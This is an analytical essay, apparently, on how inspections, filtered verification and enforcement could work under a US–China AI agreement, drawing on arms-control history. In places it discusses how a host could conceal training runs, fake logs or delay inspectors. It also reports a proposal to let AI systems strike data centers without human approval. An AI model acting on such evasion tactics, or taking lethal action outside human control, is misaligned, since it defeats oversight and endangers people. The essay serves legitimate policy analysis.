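The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) uses it to compare who did the inspecting. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. These percentages would fit counts of 58 and 3 out of 61 bilateral mechanisms, and 18 out of 38 multilateral ones.

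Governments can arrange visits directly when there are only two of them, but not in a large group. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, or 18,528 pairs of countries, so it uses a common inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

A US–China agreement would normally use foreign inspection, judging by this record. But the figures only show what governments chose and don't measure which inspectors found more violations. Many of the bilateral mechanisms also come from the same few US–Soviet treaties, so they are not 61 independent decisions.

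Bilateral treaties also gave more protection to national technical means, such as satellites. The database's ten clauses against interfering with these means and its seven bans on concealment are all in bilateral treaties. An AI agreement could likewise forbid operators to hide cooling equipment from satellites.

### At the factory gates in Votkinsk and Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never make more. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of these missiles, the SS-20, and went on assembling a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The United States needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving the factory in SS-25 containers.

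Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. They could stop and measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray part of a missile container, and open a few containers each year. Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, in the same way.

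The inspectors didn't need to see the production lines, because a finished missile had to leave by the gate. This protected most, but not all, of the factory's secrets. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent several missiles out unscanned during a dispute over how the new X-ray machine would operate.

The treaty also allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections at declared sites, with 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Earlier in 1987, the United States had proposed letting each side inspect suspected sites anywhere on the other's territory. It backed away from the idea once the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, because American intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors on their premises.

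Guards at a data center's gate could count chips in the same way. But they could not tell what the chips were doing, because a trained model leaves through a network cable. The Glass Perimeter attempts to build an equivalent gate for data.

### What international inspectorates do differently

The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so a typical site gets two or three. It relies on seals and cameras in between. In the Uppsala database, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival party. A host country can refuse individual nuclear inspectors.

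The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, who monitor the destruction of chemical weapons and visit commercial plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Its inspectors watched the United States destroy its stockpile, which was finished in 2023, and have monitored the destruction of weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China. Both governments have therefore let international inspectors into highly sensitive places.

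The United States and China have both kept limits on international inspectors' access. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Both governments decide which civilian nuclear plants to offer for international inspection. If either kept the same discretion over data centers, it could exclude the ones its rival most wanted to see.

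*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would start with joint model tests and later try data center inspections. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. This would give China a reason to join, since it has few other legal ways to get the best chips, but the US would have to reverse its policy of withholding them.

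An inspectorate for AI would also struggle to hire experts. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the American centre that tests AI models has an annual budget of only $15 million. That would pay thirty engineers at $500,000 each, with nothing left for equipment. Delo adds that many of China's best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to read companies' internal logs.

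The OPCW also loses experience because its inspectors can serve only seven years. Its procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed since. But AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need frequent retraining and new procedures.

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another, which would also be useful between two rivals. But if the United States and China were the only members, they would control the organisation's budget and rules, and its neutral staff would have no other governments to back them in a dispute.

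### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose much broader access, which they call whole-lab inspection. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centers, examine the hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to:

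- company messages and work logs
- code repositories, where programmers store their work
- records of which jobs the chips are running

Choussat and Khoja point out that companies already collect most of this information. They log their experiments, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors would see roughly what a company's head of information security sees, but could not change anything. AI agents would help inspectors search the records.

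Whole-lab inspection could show why a company was running a calculation, which power meters and network taps reveal poorly. If an agreement restricted the use of AI to design better AI, inspectors could examine the largest jobs and ask what they were for. They could check how long AI agents worked unattended and whether an agent could start a training run by itself. For post-training, they could measure how much a model had improved and see whether the training data concerned a permitted subject, such as medicine. These inspections would therefore help check the MIRI draft's restrictions on research and the declared runs that Daley's agreement would allow.

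In the United States, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a related proposal to place independent evaluators with employee-level access inside AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. These evaluators would not work for a rival government, so a company would risk much less by admitting them.

Choussat and Khoja think that inspectors would find prohibited training runs easily. That seems plausible if a company keeps honest records, but less so if its government helps it to cheat. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools. The inspectors would depend on logs written by the company's own software. Faking a whole company's messages, code and experiments consistently would be harder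 than faking one meter reading. But a government could avoid having to fake them by moving a few dozen engineers to a military site without inspectors. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking, satellites and electricity data to find such a project, so their proposal has the same weaknesses as those methods.

Inspectors would also have too much to read. If a company's 3,000 employees each write 50 messages a day, and an inspector can read 1,000 messages a day, reading the messages alone would take 150 inspectors. AI would have to do most of the reading. Inspectors who used the company's own model would be trusting a tool that the company controlled, and a Chinese model that had read all of an American company's code could extract the company's methods as easily as it could find violations.

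### Whether the secrets are already out

Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because governments can already steal AI companies' secrets. Secrets leak when employees change jobs, publish research or discuss breakthroughs in company-wide chats. Spies can also bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or hide spyware in equipment. A country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival.

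There is some support for this. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI companies. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders but not a state. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing American model weights. Both are judgments about what a thief could do, and neither establishes how much China has taken.

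China's lag in AI gives a rough idea of how much of the American lead inspectors could give away. Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Following includes training on the answers of American models, reading published research, picking up gossip and stealing secrets. Together, these save China about seven months. If China already learned everything American labs know in these ways, the remaining gap would come from something else, such as its shortage of chips. If a third of the gap instead came from knowledge that has not leaked, inspectors could give away about two months of the American lead.

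Inspectors would also learn more than most spies do. A spy may get a few files and risks arrest, while an inspector could read the current code every day and ask an engineer to explain it. Companies can make theft harder, and Wiblin thinks Congress might require them to, but they could not block inspectors who had a legal right to read the code.

The leak could even make covert sites harder to find, because a covert project using more efficient methods learned from inspections would need fewer chips and less power.

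So the claim that little extra would leak is too strong, though how much the leak matters depends on the agreement. If an agreement stops both countries from training larger models, a company has less use for a stolen method. Under Daley's terms, the race would continue, and the leading country would give up commercial secrets in return for a warning.

The two countries would also have different secrets to protect. Several leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so they have less to hide than OpenAI or Anthropic. China might be more worried about inspectors learning how many smuggled chips its companies use, or how reliable Huawei's chips are.

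### Access that reassures and exposes

Inspections may put a country's military security at risk as well as its trade secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this military risk, as Daley recounts in War on the Rocks. A government has to show enough to prove that it is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the inspecting side without revealing more than the host can accept.

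The earlier calculation of what a clean report is worth can illustrate this. Suppose that one party again starts with a 20% suspicion that the other is cheating, and will stay in the agreement only if a clean report brings that below 10%. If d is the chance that inspectors would find a violation, then

0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8) < 0.1

This requires d to be above 56%. If the host thinks that access that would find more than 40% of violations would endanger its security, a clean report lowers the suspicion only to 13%. The two governments then have no deal, even if both are honest and want one.

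Some weapons make the trade-off easier than others. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely at what is inside. An AI data center is visible from space like a silo, but one building may be used for commercial, scientific and military work.

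*人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Kankan News, describes a CNAS report whose author suggested that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency assess what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centers that train or run artificial general intelligence. A Chinese AI expert responded that such talk shows American anxiety. The register that an AI agreement requires would supply some of that intelligence by giving the location and size of every declared site. Visiting inspectors would also see the power lines and cooling equipment.

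Governments have misused inspections before. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American officials admitted this to reporters in January 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

Secrecy also helped defeat a plan for biological inspections. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. Drug companies worried that visitors would learn about their microbes and production methods. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and business secrets at risk without making compliance more certain. The government also had undisclosed biodefence projects to protect, which newspapers revealed a few weeks later. Daley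 notes that disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure.

The United States objected that the visits would reveal too much about honest laboratories without revealing enough about dishonest ones. An AI agreement could face the same criticism, particularly if inspectors had wide access to commercial companies but little to military data centers.

### How narrow data become revealing

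Governments could respond by collecting less. Daley's objection is that better analysis tools, including AI, let a rival draw more conclusions from the same data. Suppose a data center with 100,000 H100-class chips reports only how many chip-hours it uses each day. If use stays near the maximum for 60 days and then drops, a rival can guess that a training run has ended. At half speed, its size would be

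100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The rival now knows roughly how large the next model is and can expect its release within months. It can combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, and might then learn who is building the model and where equipment tends to fail. It can also store the data, so a government has to consider what future AI systems could infer from them.

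| What inspectors collect | What it helps to establish | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | No declared chips are missing | Which buildings to attack |
| Daily power use | Whether chips ran undeclared jobs | Timing of training runs, frequency of breakdowns |
| Job logs | Whether the declared work explains the chip-hours | Research priorities |
| Code and messages | The purpose of a project | Methods, key employees, security flaws |
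| A yes-or-no answer from a sealed room | Whether sampled jobs followed the rules | Very little |

Daley therefore wants any monitoring system to have what he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks nobody has proven that such a system can be built for AI data centers and withstand a hostile state.

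### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

Arms-control negotiators have often used managed access, which lets inspectors in but restricts what they see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

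Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads in each other's bases, but the host could cover the warheads, so inspectors saw how many there were without seeing their design. Choussat and Khoja cite these inspections to argue that inspectors could surely check work logs. The precedent supports counting covered chips better than it supports reading a company's code.

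Filtered outputs apply the same principle to data. Amodo suggests the parties agree on narrow claims to check while the operator withholds its weights, training data and customer data. One yes-or-no answer a week is 52 bits a year, about as much data as a seven-letter word. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both parties have verified, where sensitive evidence could be checked without either government seeing it.

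A small trial has shown that part of this works between partners. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used confidential computing to let outsiders check an AI system. Lawfare argues that others could use the approach at scale today. But none of the three was trying to cheat or spy on the others, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that data center security would need serious investment before the approach could be used for highly sensitive calculations. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to reopen.

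The parties could also use neutral inspectors from third countries, who would see the details but tell the two governments only whether a site had passed. Both governments would then have to trust that summary. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, technical staff would pass everything on unfiltered. That protects the parties against biased inspectors but gives up most of the secrecy that neutral staff could provide. The Iraqi case also shows that a government can still recruit inspectors who work for an international body.

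Joint tests could show which of these methods deserve trust before anything important depends on them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured the force of a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure explosions. They agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats the experiment as a precedent. The paper considers whether joint research could spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information, and finds verification one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together.

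The two countries could test an inspection method on a model whose weights are already public, running on older chips in a third country. American engineers would try to hide a training run from Chinese inspectors, and then the teams would swap roles. Both sides would learn how often the method failed, without losing much if it leaked.

### The Safe AI Forum paper and the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

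Researchers from both countries have started to discuss verification together. In March 2026, Peking University and the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, held a workshop where more than twenty Chinese and American experts discussed international AI agreements, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). On 24 November, the forum published a paper by twelve authors, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese AI policy.

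*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would have better evidence that the other was keeping its commitments. The countries would first have to turn general goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, no inspector could confirm that "AI remains under human control", but inspectors might confirm that a particular data center did no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP in June.

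The group describes three approaches and regards them as complementary. Oversight-based verification presumably relies on people with access, such as auditors and inspectors. Proof-based verification would use technical evidence that a claim is true, such as a cryptographic proof, and infrastructure-based verification would use the hardware and data centers themselves. Combining them could offset some of each one's weaknesses. For example, a proof can confirm a calculation but not its purpose. An auditor can ask about the purpose, but may miss a hidden calculation.

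The joint paper takes a more cautious view of putting any of this into practice. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and says that arrangements acceptable to both countries "will require further research, testing and engagement" with officials and industry. It also discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, and presents this work as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures. Choussat and Khoja, by contrast, think that only political will is missing. The joint paper's caution seems better founded, since nobody has tested whole-lab inspection between rivals. Still, Chinese scholars put their names to a paper that treats verification with the United States as worth developing, although they do not speak for their government.

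The older channel is a dialogue between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, which began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits it with helping to prepare the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue has also produced three reports on terminology. These matter for inspections because inspectors could hardly enforce a limit on "training" if the line between training and inference fell in different places in English and Chinese.

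Chinese researchers draw on those discussions in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, proposes more expert talks on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI. She worries that one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests common ways of classifying risks and wants the two governments to build on their agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons.

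Neither of them proposes inspections. Sun explains that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make talks even harder. He would begin with less sensitive subjects, so inspections of frontier data centers would come late, if at all.

### Chinese views of foreign inspectors

No Chinese official appears to have publicly accepted or rejected foreign inspection of AI data centers. The closest statements support safety measures in general terms. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He named them alongside laws and regulations, so he may well have meant systems each government runs at home. MIRI has a stake in presenting China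 as open to a treaty.

In the same month, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to putting one country's security above that of others. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) links this to a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. American inspectors in Chinese data centers would obviously attract that suspicion, especially while Washington restricts the chips those data centers can buy.

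Chinese experts and media have shown more interest in measures that do not require foreigners to enter the building. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) compares the new channel for AI incidents with the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which let leaders communicate quickly without opening anything to inspection. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, supports records that reveal tampering and cryptographic proofs that keep a company's weights and data secret. Xiao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Dong, has argued in Foreign Policy that the two countries can build technical confidence while they remain rivals (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). The filtered methods therefore seem more likely to win Chinese support than whole-lab inspection.

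China's experience of inspections is mixed. In 1993, the United States claimed that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials search the ship with American experts present, and they found none. The United States refused to apologise, and the case remains a well-known grievance in China. A few years later, during negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted on-site inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's executive council, but the final text requires 30 votes out of 51. In 1997, China did agree to mutual inspections of troops near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian countries.

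A dispute over accounting may be the closest parallel to inspecting an AI company. US law requires an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of every company listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board inspect the auditors of Chinese companies, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would expel these companies from US exchanges if the refusal continued, and in August 2022 China agreed to the inspections.

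More than thirty American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They could interview the auditors and see complete files, but they could not copy some of the sensitive information. They examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. Beijing accepted foreign inspectors who could find real problems once refusing them had serious consequences and the procedure gave its secrets some protection. But just before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producer PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which took them out of the inspectors' reach. Under an AI agreement, a government could similarly avoid inspection of its most sensitive work by moving it into military data centers.

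## What happens when a violation is found

Suppose the power readings at a declared Chinese data center with 100,000 H100-class chips indicate far more computing than its job records account for. A discrepancy like this only gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. The two governments then have to decide what it means before either can respond, and the suspected government takes part in most of those decisions.

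### From an anomaly to a judgment

Somebody has to decide whether the discrepancy matters. Under Daley's proposal, the joint secretariat would decide. Under the MIRI draft, the technical staff would pass the raw data to both governments, and the US could decide for itself. The operator can delay the decision by blaming a faulty meter and offering to recalibrate it.

American officials would then ask Beijing for an explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer such a request, but a government that wants more time can send a partial answer and wait for the next question. An honest government may also be unable to answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how smuggling could leave even Beijing unable to say where some of China's chips are. Washington would probably take this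 for concealment, and the deal could fail even though both sides wanted it.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the next step is a challenge inspection. China could veto one in the MIRI draft's two-member council, because the other member could not outvote it. Even after agreeing to a visit, China could hold up the inspectors' visas, invoke safety rules or dispute which rooms the request covers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited such delays. Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle a dispute over access, an eight-member commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply. A decision needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it.

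The parties must then judge the evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union created a private commission for this in 1972, and it settled some minor complaints, such as a Soviet one about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites. It could not settle the case of a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The six-year dispute did the United States little harm, because the radar was unfinished and American satellites could watch the construction. A delay like that could do more harm under an AI agreement, because a training run could be over in weeks.

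### Whether the finding comes in time

The table shows how long a host could take without missing a deadline. It assumes that inspectors compare power readings with job records once a month. The other limits come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and, for access, the Iran agreement.

| Stage | Time allowed | Days since the run began |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly comparison reveals the discrepancy | 30 days | 30 |
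| Host government explains | 10 days | 40 |
| Parties settle access | 24 days | 64 |
| Inspectors search the site | 3.5 days | 68 |
| Inspectors deliver their final report | 30 days | 98 |

The 100,000 chips would finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on day 116, so the report would arrive 18 days before the run ended. With 500,000 chips, the run would take 23 days and end before the first monthly comparison. 5,000 chips would finish a run up to the MIRI draft's ceiling in less than five days. The host may also miss these deadlines, since governments can take far longer to act. The US Commerce Department, for example, took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed.

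Finding a violation after the model has been trained is much less useful, because the model is easy to copy. A 200-gigabyte model can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. Inspectors could supervise the deletion of one copy but could not prove that no others existed. The owner would still need chips to use the model, so taking away the data center would limit how many copies could run at once. But four H100s have enough memory to hold a model of that size, and the MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 unmonitored.

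The parties could save time by agreeing that inspectors may halt a suspicious job while the dispute continues. The host would lose some computing time if the suspicion proved false, and the accuser could call for halts just to slow a competitor. The agreement might therefore need to limit the number of halts or require compensation.

Kokotajlo would shorten the first stage instead. If auditors come once a month, he argues, a company can do as it likes for a month after they leave, and a few auditors may mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Under Plan A, the logs of research data centers would be published as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments could raise the alarm at once. This might reduce the 30 days to hours for activity that appears in the logs, but it would not shorten the argument that follows. In about 100 war games that Kokotajlo's team has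 run, the United States and China have agreed to shut down AI worldwide a number of times, but usually too late.

### Why governments rarely ask for a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty has allowed them since 1997 and several governments have accused others of violations. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect can present the result as proof of innocence. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return.

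Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that states don't use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Under a US–China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power, able to retaliate with tariffs or export restrictions. An American official allegedly delayed action even against a company, Megaspeed, to protect trade with China.

A request for access can also provoke the crisis it was supposed to prevent. In 1992, nuclear inspectors correctly concluded that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision and negotiated a freeze in 1994, but tested a bomb in 2006.

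Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. Neither government would have to make an accusation, since they would have agreed in advance on what counts as an anomaly. But they would have to choose the threshold carefully. If 1,000 sites report every day and the trigger misfires once in 10,000 reports, it sends inspectors on about 37 pointless visits a year:

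1,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 37

That is nearly twice the largest yearly quota of short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but a violator who knew it could stay just below it. The host could still refuse to let inspectors in, unless the agreement treated refusal as a violation. And a covert site sends no computing data, so the trigger would work mainly against misuse of declared chips.

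A simpler remedy might be a yearly inspection quota like the one the INF Treaty set for declared sites. Neither side had to give a reason for using its quota, so a visit did not imply an accusation. An AI agreement could extend such a quota to a few undeclared buildings a year. The US could then inspect a suspicious warehouse along with several it had no doubts about, and China would not know which one had prompted the inspections.

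### Responses short of destruction

Closer inspection is the mildest response to a proven or probable violation. The parties might post permanent inspectors at the site or seal some of its chips. This works well when a company is responsible, since the host government also wants the violation to end. If the government itself is responsible, it would probably refuse the added inspection, or accept it and move the work elsewhere.

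Trade penalties need no cooperation from the violator. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the standard forms of pressure. But each country depends on the other's goods, and companies that lose business will lobby their own government to relent. A penalty is easier to impose if it takes effect by default. Under the Iran agreement, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and Russia and China could not block it, though they rejected the result.

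Chips could also be designed to shut down by default. Kokotajlo suggests that American chips should need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. Either government could then stop the other's chips by withholding the code, without sending anyone into a building. He concedes that someone might hack such a switch or install a backdoor. Governments would also be tempted to use the switch in unrelated trade disputes, and a shutdown would harm hospitals or banks that relied on the chips as well as the violator.

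The other party could also resume racing. This threat is fairly credible because a government that believes its rival is cheating has its own reasons to resume. It may also have to decide quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But a government that resumes racing gives up the agreement and every inspection it provides, so resuming is out of proportion to a small violation.

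### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A also includes a more drastic response. Its parties go on building data centers during the slowdown, so a race after the deal collapsed would use far more computing power than one today. The plan would prevent this by making the new data centers easy for the rival to destroy. In addition to the shutdown codes, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would presumably destroy its chips rather than surrender them. China would do the same to the American sites in Mongolia.

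Kokotajlo prefers this plan to missile strikes on data centers in Northern Virginia, which could easily start a world war. The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. He says the parties could choose another country if Canada refused. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as governments with their own interests.

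Tom Davidson's Forethought paper *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines whether the threat would work. He fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much compute makes this about five times faster. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would take a year without this growth would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 5²) and about 14 hours in 2040 (8,760 ÷ 5⁴). Even a few days to detect the violation or seize the data centers could be too long. Meanwhile, the violator might copy the model elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the sites.

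Davidson is most worried that the other government would decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the country that has kept the agreement must strike first and lose its own data centers in return. Let C be the cost of losing them, L the loss if the violator's project succeeds, and p the chance that it will succeed if left alone. Destroying the data centers makes sense only if

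p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If losing the data centers would be a tenth as bad as being overtaken, the government should act once p exceeds 10%. If the economy comes to depend on AI and losing them becomes half as bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The threat therefore weakens as the data centers become more valuable.

China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destroying all chips outside storage would leave it with a tenth of American compute, down from more than half. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both also keep chips from before the deal in storage, where the rival cannot destroy them. The United States owns 80% of these older chips and China owns 8%. Davidson adds that the parties would have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. That could mean destroying most of the physical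 economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and thinks this is good, because a government would then destroy compute only to stop something worse. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He also concedes that a country might defy the threat and that others might not carry it out. For example, a new American president might believe that companies have found a safe route to superintelligence and let them proceed. Other governments might doubt it but not be frightened enough to wreck their economies, so they would hope for the best. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

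His reply is reasonable if the extra years make AI safer. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, expects researchers to learn more about controlling AI in that time, which would counteract the added danger of a faster explosion. The review leaves open how risky the growth in compute would be. But Plan A's design also relies on the threat itself. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, co-author Thomas Larsen concludes in a supplement that building more data centers is a good idea only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable. Davidson would start by banning new data centers and allowing slow progress in software. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, though he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

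### Whether the threat invites a first strike

Friedman warns that vulnerable data centers could encourage pre-emption, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear-armed countries keep some missiles on submarines, which are likely to survive an attack, so their leaders can wait before responding. A data center in Mongolia cannot be hidden, and a government that expects to lose it soon has a reason to use it first, perhaps for the prohibited training run.

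The comparison with a nuclear first strike is limited, because destroying a rival's data centers does not remove its ability to retaliate, which depends on troops and codes held elsewhere. A government is more tempted to race first, or to seize its own sites before the rival arrives. Davidson describes this spiral, in which a government is tempted to start an intelligence explosion because it fears that another is about to start one.

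Such mistakes are more likely when the warning is unclear. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can show that an AI project has become intolerably dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures scenario, compares this to learning of a nuclear attack from experts known for disagreeing. It adds that a government might use the threat for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from destroying both countries' data centers.

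Under a related doctrine, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This also depends on each state seeing what its rival is doing, and in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) considers that harder than the doctrine's proponents acknowledge. The proponents suggest openness about data centers, sites far from cities, and escalation steps known to both sides in advance. These measures could reduce casualties and some misunderstandings, but governments would still have to interpret ambiguous research.

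Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but also make a false alarm far more dangerous. It would also contradict the understanding on human control of military operations that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in November.

### Three inspections or seven

Since no inspection system removes all doubt, governments have to decide how much they can accept. The 1963 test-ban dispute over three or seven inspections a year was about this decision. Suppose that 50 tremors a year were impossible to identify from a distance, and that five of them were secret nuclear tests. Three inspections at random would have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test:

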